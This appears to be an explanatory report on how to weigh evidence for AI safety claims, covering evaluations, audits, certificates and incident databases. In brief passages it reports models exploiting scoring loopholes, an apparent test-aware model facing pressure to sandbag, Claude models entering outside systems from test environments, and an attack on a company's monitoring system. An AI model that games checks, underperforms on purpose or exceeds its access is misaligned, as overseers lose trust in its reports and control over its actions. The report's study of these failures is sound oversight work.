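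A test can make a model look safer than it is, and the set-up that does so depends on the risk the buyer is worried about. A test of whether a model can help with hacking should draw out its best performance, because a weak set-up would understate the danger. A test of whether a model will miss a heart attack can mislead if the set-up is too strong. A researcher who types in every symptom in perfect order gets the assistant's best performance, but participants in Bean and colleagues' triage experiment got much worse results than the models did alone. A clinic should therefore ask for tests under typical conditions, and perhaps bad ones.

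The playbook also lists faults that evaluators should look for in every assessment. The task may be broken, or the model may exploit a loophole in the scoring, refuse the task, have seen the answers in training, or deliberately do badly. These faults can change a result a great deal. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could reliably complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from loopholes, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

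In another case, Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose by telling it, in effect, that high scores might lead its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo found signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in a control condition. OpenAI reports both findings and acknowledges that the model's apparent suspicion makes its correct answers harder to interpret.

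OpenAI's playbook gives guidance to the outside evaluators who test the company's own models, which is a little awkward. OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool, and warns that evaluators with too large a budget may overstate how likely or severe a problem is. Still, most of the advice would lead to tougher tests of OpenAI's models, since stronger harnesses and larger budgets tend to reveal more dangerous abilities. The bigger gap, which OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, is that the playbook doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment (whether a model will act against its developers' intentions), which is a large part of what METR and Apollo study.

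### What evaluation reports leave out

A reader can judge *d* and *s* only if the report gives the terms of the test. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, and recorded what each disclosed.

| What the report disclosed | Reports out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Their access, computing resources or time | 7 |
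| A way for the public to send feedback or corrections | 5 |
| Whether anyone reviewed the report before publication | 4 |
| The evaluators' background | 3 |
| How the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contract | 3 |
| What would make the results out of date | 0 |

The reports were much better at disclosing what the evaluators tested and how. The three that disclosed something about selection or contracts mostly did so for the people who provided human scores for comparison, not for the evaluators.

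Seven of the twenty reports came from METR, Apollo or government institutes. Three of the seven gave some information about access, but all seven scored zero for disclosing how the evaluators were selected and paid. The only three reports that scored above zero on that point came from developers.

Staufer and colleagues graded only disclosure, so a report with a low score may describe an excellent test. Their sample is small, and their scale has only three grades, from nothing to comprehensive. People can also lie on a form. METR has changed its practice since then, as its notes on redactions show, but the omissions matter for old reports that people still cite. The missing expiry conditions matter most for a product like the triage assistant, because a clean report on the June version would have no date or event after which the company had to stop quoting it.

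The researchers propose an "audit card", a checklist of these details that evaluators could attach to a report. Ten interviews with people who design, write or use evaluations suggest that people now judge evaluators mostly by reputation and by impressions of their past work. That may be enough while there are only a handful of evaluators who all know each other, but the card might help a clinic manager, who has no such impressions to rely on.

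### The dispute over independence and competence

Anthropic's decision to host METR intensified an older argument about embedded evaluators. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says unequivocally that it is not.

Part of the case rests on personal and financial ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. The free tokens are also worth a lot of money. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers hold investments in Anthropic, funded the organisation METR was spun out of and, more recently, a RAND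 programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that this money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof.

METR's best reply to the accusation of bias is what it has published. In May 2026, it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the section didn't adequately support the "very low" rating given to catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research. METR also published unwelcome results from the three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring system. An evaluator that existed to flatter Anthropic would be unlikely to publish either finding, but a milder bias could still have led METR to tone down a criticism or avoid an awkward line of inquiry.

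METR also has ties that could bias it towards finding danger. Several of its donors, including Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, come from the effective altruism movement, where many people believe that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. METR says in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of such systems. A sceptic about those dangers could fairly worry that METR will find what it expects to find. Someone who thinks METR is too close to Anthropic should discount its reassurances and take its criticisms seriously, while someone who thinks it is too alarmed should do the reverse. Publishing the evidence helps with both worries because readers can then check the reasoning.

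METR's dependence on Anthropic for access is a harder objection to answer. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's invitation, and METR's staff know it. A commenter on Buck Shlegeris's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* compares this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that kept quiet about Enron because Enron was too big a client to lose. METR doesn't earn fees from Anthropic, but access may matter as much to a research group as fees do to an accountant. The October terms offer partial protection, because METR can publish without Anthropic's consent and Anthropic would have to expel it publicly. But they don't oblige Anthropic to give any evaluator access next year. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.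 That honest description fits badly with the comparison to a bank supervisor.

Gyges also notes that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. A team that small can find flaws in a monitoring system but can't vouch for a whole company, so a buyer shouldn't take METR's silence on a subject as approval.

The complaint about competence comes partly from inside METR. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" at best. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. The companies' claims are also too imprecise to verify. Cotra thinks outside evaluators should for now act less like auditors and more like scientists, gathering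 evidence on open questions and publishing as much of it as they can. Other researchers could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra had expected some redactions, but six weeks after the essay, Anthropic's redactions removed the majority of the evidence that METR had relied on most in its November assessment.

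*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* draws a harsher conclusion from the same immaturity. It argues that caution should be the starting point because experts disagree wildly about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and that evaluators do harm by taking the burden of proof off the companies. That is a fair warning about how people use evaluations, since weak tests favour a company that can release a model whenever outsiders fail to find a problem. But a company that had to prove its model safe would still need someone outside to check the proof.

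Better access won't make up for weak methods. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the October agreement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

The clinics are in a better position on this point than the AI laboratories. Nobody yet knows how to measure reliably whether a model would resist human control, but medical researchers have long experience of following up patients and counting missed heart attacks. The university could apply these methods to a random sample of the assistant's conversations if the company handed over the logs and the clinics gave it access to the patients' outcomes.

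## Audits and certificates

An evaluator measures how a system behaves, while an auditor checks a company or its system against an existing written statement, such as the company's own claim, a law or a published standard. An audit's result depends heavily on what the statement was, who chose it and who paid for the audit.

### How an audit runs

Suppose the clinics' insurer asks an auditor to check the triage company's main safeguard, nurse review of flagged conversations. The auditor first needs criteria specific enough for two auditors to reach the same answer. "A nurse opens every flagged conversation within ten minutes" is specific enough, but "nurses review doubtful cases promptly" is too vague. A company that writes its own criteria can make them easy to meet. If the triage company had allowed an hour, it would have passed on the night a nurse took fifty minutes to open the flagged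 conversation of the man who died of a heart attack.

An audit's scope is the set of versions, sites and dates it covers. If the scope leaves out nights, or the eighty clinics that use the Spanish version, the auditor may miss the worst delays.

Nobody can read every record, so the auditor draws a random sample. If none of 60 sampled flags is late, the true rate of late flags could still be nearly 5% at the 95% confidence limit, or almost 2,000 in a year with 40,000 flags. Lowering that limit to 1% would take a sample of about 300, also with no late flags.

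A sample drawn from the log of flags also can't include a flag that the software failed to log. Accountants normally deal with this problem by checking in both directions. They trace ledger entries back to receipts to detect invented entries, and receipts forward to the ledger to detect missing ones. The auditor of the clinics could likewise start from hospital admissions for heart attacks and look for the matching flags.

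An auditor can learn from interviews that the records are misleading. A nurse might explain that colleagues on a busy shift open every flag at once to stop the timer, then read them later. The auditor can also test the safeguard directly by posing as a patient with chest pain at three in the morning and timing the response.

Suppose the auditor finds that nine of the sixty sampled flags were late. The best estimate is that 15% of all flags were late, though the true figure could be from about 7% to 27%. The company should be able to correct factual errors (one of the nine might be a duplicate) but not to negotiate the conclusion.

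The auditor then gives an opinion. In financial auditing, a clean opinion means the accounts meet the criteria in all important respects, and a qualified opinion means they do, with a stated exception. An adverse opinion means they don't, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to tell. Accountants also distinguish two levels of assurance. An auditor has to do much more work to say "in our opinion, the company met the criteria" than to say "nothing came to our attention to suggest that it didn't", although a hurried buyer may read the two statements as the same.

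Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the system can change after the audit, whereas last year's accounts can't. They want every finding to come with the assumptions it rests on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For the clinics, the opinion should lapse if the nurses' queue changes, just as it would with a new version of the assistant. To keep findings current, Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

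### Outcomes, products and management systems

Two companies can both truthfully say they were "independently audited" even if their auditors examined different things. An outcome audit checks how much harm occurred. For the triage assistant, an auditor would trace patients, count serious cases and check whether they exceeded the claimed limit of 1 in 100,000 conversations. A product audit checks whether a particular version meets stated requirements, such as recommending urgent care in at least 95% of a set of written emergencies. A management-system audit checks whether the company has procedures for managing its AI and follows them.

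After the heart attack death, an outcome audit would add the death to its count. A product audit might find that the software sorts flags by arrival time, but only if the requirements covered the queue. A management-system audit would check whether the company recorded the death, investigated the cause, assigned someone to fix it and confirmed that the fix worked. A company could do all of this and still have an assistant that harms too many people, so a management-system audit is mainly evidence that the company acts responsibly, and only indirect evidence that the assistant is safe.

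### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

The best-known standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people and society, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, event logs and information for users. The organisation states which controls it applies and justifies leaving out the rest.

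ISO writes the standard but doesn't issue certificates. A company hires a certification body, whose auditors usually begin with the documents and return later to see whether staff follow them. The company has to deal with any major failure to meet the standard before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a surveillance visit each year. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies.

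The certificate means the auditors found that, at the time of the audit, the part of the organisation named in the scope had a management system that met the standard. It doesn't mean that any model is accurate or any deployment safe. The standard sets no maximum rate of missed emergencies, because each organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. In principle, the triage company could be certified with a limit of one serious case per 1,000 conversations, 100 times the limit it advertises. The scope could also be limited to "development of the triage platform at head office", which would exclude everything the clinics do with it.

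Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In 2026 it disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The certificate didn't guarantee that such incidents wouldn't happen, but they don't prove that it was undeserved. The standard requires companies to find and correct failures, so a certified company can still have them, and the disclosures may even be a sign that this process was working.

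A certificate should raise a buyer's confidence less if many careless companies could get one. If 90% of careful applicants obtain it and so do 60% of careless ones, perhaps by paying a consultant to write the documents, having the certificate multiplies the odds that a company is careful by 1.5. A company that fails can also fix the paperwork and try again, and it has no reason to publicise the failure. A buyer would learn much more from the auditors' detailed report than from the certificate, particularly from the list of problems they found and how long each took to fix.

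### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. The levels show how much the auditors had to take on trust.

| Level | Access | Taken on trust | Conclusion the auditors can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited, with heavy use of information the company supplies | Much of what the company says | Mainly the properties of a particular system |
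| 2 | More non-public information | Less of what the company says | A broader view that includes risks across the company |
| 3 | Deep enough to assess all relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | A judgment on the company as a whole |
| 4 | Deep enough to expose deliberate deception | Nothing that could hide a significant deception | As at level 3, and that the company hasn't deceived the auditors in any way that matters |

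Auditors' access includes the insides of models, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach level 2 soon. They judge levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilots to make them so.

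The same levels can be applied to the triage company. At level 1, its auditors might get the June version of the assistant and a written description of how flags reach a nurse. They could test the assistant thoroughly but would have to assume the description was accurate. At level 2 they could read internal records and interview nurses and engineers, and would have a good chance of discovering the badly sorted queue. At level 3 they would check all the company's products and processes and assume very little. At level 4 they would have to rule out doctored logs, which is hard when the company owns the computers that produce the evidence. It would be even harder at a large AI developer, where auditors would also need proof that the model they examined is the one the company runs.

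The level measures confidence in the audit's conclusion, not the company's performance. A level 1 audit can uncover a scandal, and a level 4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company is reckless. If a company advertises "audited to level 2" without the findings, readers therefore can't tell whether the conclusion was favorable.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which carry out this kind of assessment and would benefit from more demand for it, so the paper's argument that audits should become routine calls for some caution. This conflict of interest matters less for the levels, because they expose the weaknesses of current audits, including those by METR and Apollo Research.

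### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Most AI audits are voluntary, so companies that expect to do badly can avoid them. One remedy is to make audits compulsory, which New York City tried with Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check the tools each year for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

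The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects members of one group with how often it selects members of the group it favours most:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women on to an interview, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below four fifths as a rough sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum. It also doesn't require the tool to be effective at picking employees.

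In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates, searching as a job applicant would. Among 391 employers, the investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The 373 employers without an audit report, about 95% of those in the study, might have had no scoring tool, had a tool outside the law's definition or broken the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and the city's rules interpret that narrowly. A tool is covered if its score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor or overrides the other factors. An employer that treats the score as one consideration among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell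 anyone.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may have ratios that high, or the same discretion may have kept worse results from being published. An employer whose audit came out badly could ask its lawyers to reconsider whether the tool was covered, and then publish nothing. Compulsory audits can therefore have the same selection bias as customer success stories.

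Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that the auditors also had trouble with the law, which had not clearly defined which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors, software vendors and employers had largely settled these questions among themselves.

The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025) found that the city had done little to discover violations. The responsible city department relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When state auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, staff sent three quarters of the calls to the wrong place. The department had itself checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

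Those 17 are only potential violations, and the state's auditors had the same problem with the definition as the students. Still, two sets of officials reviewed the same companies and reached very different results, which suggests that the department's low count reflected how it checked for violations more than how employers behaved.

New York's law was narrow, its fines started at no more than $500 and the city barely enforced it, so the city's experience doesn't show that compulsory audits can't work. But it does show that a register of hiring tools was missing. If every employer had to register its tools, including those it considered exempt, a missing audit would be informative, just as an unpublished drug trial is to a reader who has the FDA's list of trials.

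### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The New York law also let employers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do in most business audits. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client to a more lenient rival. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the harm this can do and the effect of changing the arrangement.

Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers made unannounced visits to some of these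 plants to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how informative a clean report was. If auditors never reported a compliant plant as over the limit, they cleared 52 of every 59 plants that exceeded it, or 88%. A clean report was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely for a compliant plant as for one over the limit, so it should hardly have changed a regulator's view of whether a plant complied.

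The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as compliant. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, auditors would have cleared about 18% of the polluting plants, and the likelihood ratio of a clean report would have risen to nearly 6. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by better auditors.

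Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system when the researchers measured it independently at the end of the experiment. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closing a plant, for extreme violations, and honest reports put those plants at risk of such penalties.

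### How far the Gujarat result carries over to AI

Many AI auditors depend on the companies they audit for fees or, like METR, for access, so they face the same incentive that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat, India. The auditors there had an 88% false clearance rate, which shows how large the problem can be, but it may not be that large everywhere. Nobody has measured how much this incentive distorts AI audits.

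The remedy should carry over best to routine audits in which many auditors check similar deployments. The triage company's 1,000 clinics would suit it well. Each clinic could pay into a common fund, an outsider could assign auditors to clinics at random, and a second team could recheck a random tenth of the patient records. Hiring tools in New York would also suit it if the city had a list of them.

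Assigning assessors at random would be harder for the leading AI developers. There are only a handful of these developers, and few organisations have the skills to examine their most advanced models, so random selection wouldn't achieve much. An assessor picked at random might also lack the relevant expertise, since knowledge of biological weapons is little use for judging whether a company's servers are secure.

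Back-checks need something that two people can measure the same way. Engineers in Gujarat could put a probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Back-checks would also work for missed heart attacks, but not yet for a model's willingness to deceive its developers. Two honest assessors could disagree about that risk, and paying them from a central fund would not resolve the disagreement. The problem may be getting worse. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

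The experiment also tested the parts of the reform mostly together, so it doesn't show whether central payment would work without back-checks. And the plants cut their pollution in a state where the regulator could shut them down. More honest reports on AI companies would still help buyers, but they might change the companies' behaviour much less if nobody has similar power over those companies.

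Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. To check the auditors' own work, they suggest a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its inspections would partly serve the same purpose as the engineers' return visits in Gujarat.

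### The White House accord

Independent audits of AI became official American policy, in a loose sense, on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Trump published the one-page text on Truth Social, and the American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has a copy.

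As Mascellino describes, the accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company acts on them.

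This is a sensible design, similar to the arrangement large companies already use for their finances, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. Even the signatories' supporters disagreed about how much it had achieved. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

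Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article in Fortune, points out that the accord requires an outside auditor but doesn't define who may carry out the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet this requirement with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, makes the broader complaint that the accord leaves companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

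Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, as Fortune discloses. Stricter rules about who may audit would probably bring Schellman business and keep out some competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another working auditor, is open about this commercial interest. It argues that a credible market protects the public and also keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

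Their interest is a reason to be careful about the remedy, but not to doubt the gap, which anyone can confirm by reading a page of text. Accreditation suits firms that already have it, and a non-profit with ten excellent specialists might struggle with the paperwork. Desai concedes that assurance firms and technical evaluators each have skills the other lacks, and that neither is automatically qualified to judge every part of an AI system. She also warns against making audits too expensive for small developers. As an example of progress, she cites a joint service from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines a conventional examination of a firm's controls with technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter.

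People who don't sell audits have proposed similar rules, although many of them do evaluations. Eleven days before the signing, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, listed what outside evaluators need to be credible. They should control what they publish and disclose their conflicts of interest. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on the findings. The signatories also ask companies to bring in several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree.

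Anthropic's outside evaluators show how these conditions differ from the accord, which the company cites in explaining its work with them. Anthropic says evaluators should have no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it. METR, which takes no fees, probably meets the Forum's conditions on payment. Accenture might not meet the Forum's condition on other business, since it also makes money by helping clients adopt Anthropic's models. As Desai reads it, the accord wouldn't prevent a company from relying on either kind of evaluator alone.

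The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may yet fill the gap. But then the companies under audit would be writing their auditors' rules, which is a large part of what went wrong in New York. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Miranda Bogen, who directs the centre's governance lab, said shortly before the accord that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), she asks for measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix what the testers find. The accord asks companies to fix problems but relies on their own boards to make sure they do.

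Even a strict version of the accord would cover only companies that build or deploy frontier models, such as the firm whose model the triage assistant might run on. An audit of that firm's controls wouldn't cover the triage company's queue for nurses.

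## Incident reports

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, such as the death of the man whom the triage assistant told to rest during a heart attack. Public databases list thousands of incidents. Like a customer showcase, these databases are selective, though they collect failures instead of successes, and they probably contain only a small share of what happened.

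### How a harm becomes a database entry

Suppose the triage assistant contributes to 300 cases of serious harm in a year, thirty times the company's claimed limit. (The shares that follow are invented.)

Somebody first has to notice that the patient's care went wrong. When a man of 58 dies of a heart attack at home, his family may think it was just bad luck. Suppose people notice a problem in 150 of the 300 cases. They then have to connect it with the assistant, which is hard if the patient never mentioned the chat and the death certificate lists only a heart attack. Suppose they make the connection in 30 cases. Next, someone has to make the case public by suing, talking to a journalist or writing about it online. The clinic and the company would both rather settle quietly, so only six cases become public. The database's editors accept three and reject the others because the published accounts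 don't establish that the assistant played a part.

The losses multiply: 50% × 20% × 20% × 50% = 1%.

Automated monitoring detects only some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. Those services run on the provider's own computers. The company has no monitor for harm that happens elsewhere, such as when a patient follows bad advice and gets worse at home.

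An accepted case can still be hard to classify. Many researchers use a list of 24 risk types from MIT. The heart attack death could go under "false or misleading information" because the advice was wrong, under "lack of capability or robustness" because the system failed at its task, or under "overreliance and unsafe use" because the man trusted it. A researcher who counts only one of these types may miss the death. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which classified 1,331 incidents involving children, found acceptable agreement between coders on the kind of harm but only moderate agreement on how the AI had failed, so it treats its findings about failures as provisional.

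### Three collections and what they miss

Anyone can submit a published source to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets five conditions: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and at least one adequate source. The editors don't rule on whether an allegation is true, which is why many incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

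A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the injury. The man's case would qualify if his daughter had happened to visit and called an ambulance. It probably wouldn't qualify if the clinic's nurse had read the flag in time, because the nurse is one of the system's own safeguards. The database would therefore have no record of how often patients were safe only because of the nurse.

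The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automatic monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the articles come from a news service that processes over 150,000 a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD says that language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (it plausibly could) and unrelated news, and that 10 to 30 a day end up in the monitor.

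The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is large but uneven. On 17 October 2026, it contained about 18,434 incidents and hazards. The newest was a North Korean torpedo test, and two separate entries from the previous day covered the same G7 plan to rehearse for AI-driven cyberattacks. A later entry lists an attempt to defraud an elderly man as an incident, although someone stopped it in time and the official definition requires actual harm. The monitor also stops adding articles to an event after four days, so a lawsuit reported months later is likely to become a second entry, whereas an editor at the AI Incident Database would add it to the first.

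The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, the bodies that enforce product rules.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Published accounts that people submit or editors find | News articles | The system's provider |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm in which AI played a causal role | Actual harm, or an event that could plausibly lead to it | Death and other serious harm, but not near misses |
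| Size | Numbered up to 1,618 at the end of July 2026 | About 18,400 incidents and hazards in October 2026 | Reports go to authorities, not the public |
| Likely to miss | Harm inside private organisations, in routine administration or in countries with little press coverage | Harm that never makes the news | Near misses, systems outside the high-risk group, and harm that the provider hasn't connected with its product |

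The AIID's contents also depend on what its editors look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries for May to July 2026. At least fifteen concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because fake videos around an election there led Atherton to search back through the local press. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. They may be a better guide to how much goes unrecorded in countries that nobody has searched.

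### What three reports could mean

To estimate the number of harms, divide the number of reports by the share of harms that people report:

harms ≈ reports / share reported.

Three reports mean about 6 harms if people report half of them, and about 300 if they report 1%. For the triage assistant, 6 would be within the claimed limit of ten serious cases a year, and 300 would be far beyond it. A reader who doesn't know the reporting rate can't tell which is closer to the truth.

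Chance variation in how many harms get reported widens the range further. If 1% of harms are reported on average, three reports are compatible with anything from about 60 to nearly 900 harms at the 95% confidence level, and 300 harms would produce no reports about 5% of the time.

An empty incident record is weak evidence of safety. If people report 1% of serious cases, an assistant that causes 10 a year has a 90% chance of a year without a report, and one that causes 100 has a 37% chance. A year without reports therefore favors the safer assistant by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5.

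### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

In principle, researchers can estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists of them. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose a patients' group has a list of 40 harms from the triage assistant, a newspaper has a list of 30, and 6 cases are on both. The newspaper found 6 of the group's 40 cases, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all the harms, its 30 cases imply a total of 200. In general,

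N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 30) / 6 = 200,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of cases they share. The lists contain 64 different cases between them, so about 136 would be on neither.

An estimate based on six shared cases is rough. With an overlap of three, the estimate would have been 400, and with ten, 120. The estimate also doubles if the two lists describe three of the six shared cases so differently that nobody recognises them as the same.

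The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. The main AI databases don't meet this condition. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) points out that the AIID, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC (a hand-curated collection) all take their incidents from published news.

Suppose the assistant caused 2,000 harms and the press covered 200 of them. One list contains 40 of those 200 and the other contains 30, chosen independently. On average the lists will share 40 × 30 / 200 = 6 cases, and the formula will again give 200, which is the number of harms the press covered. The overlap contains no information about the other 1,800 because they could not appear on either list.

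If both lists also favour the same dramatic stories, they will share more cases and the estimate will fall. With 20 cases in common, the estimate would be 60, fewer than the press covered. If the lists have different specialities, they will share fewer cases and the estimate will be too high. An English list and a Spanish one might share only one case, which would give an estimate of 1,200.

The lists would be better if they came from different sources, such as complaints from families and a review of hospital admissions for heart attacks. Even then, the worst cases would be more likely than milder ones to appear on both.

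Checking a random sample of the records a search left out avoids this assumption. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) searched 3,754 records from the AIID and AIAAIC for failures involving AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. The searches retrieved 979 records, and 695 remained after removing 29 duplicates and 255 that didn't qualify. The paper then checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records the searches had left out and found that 23 qualified. That suggests the searches missed about 230 relevant cases and found roughly three quarters of the total. The check covers only cases already in the databases, but the triage company could check its own conversations the same way, because it has a log of all of them.

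### Why counts can't rank companies

Suppose the triage assistant has 20 reported cases of harm in a million conversations and a rival's has 5 in 100,000. The triage assistant has four times as many reports but less than half the reported rate, at 2 per 100,000 conversations compared with 5. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure. In the AIID, a company's total also depends on how many products it sells and how editors have tagged past entries.

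Incident rates can mislead even when the number of conversations is known, because some companies look harder for harm than others. Suppose two companies each have a million conversations and 100 serious harms. One follows up with patients after 30 days, asks nurses to report errors and publishes the 60 cases it finds. The other has a contact form and publishes two. The careful company appears thirty times as dangerous. If buyers ranked companies this way, they would reward the careless one, and the careful one might stop looking for harm.

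Voluntary admissions can have a similar effect. In October 2026, the Chinese company Tencent acknowledged that its AI agents had browsed the web in ways it hadn't intended, and the OECD monitor added an entry for it. A competitor that had the same problem but didn't disclose it would have no entry.

A long list of self-reported incidents can be evidence that a deployment is responsible, but also evidence that it is unsafe. A buyer can learn more by asking how the company found the incidents. If they all came from complaints or newspapers, the company probably wasn't looking for them itself.

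### What the law requires companies to report

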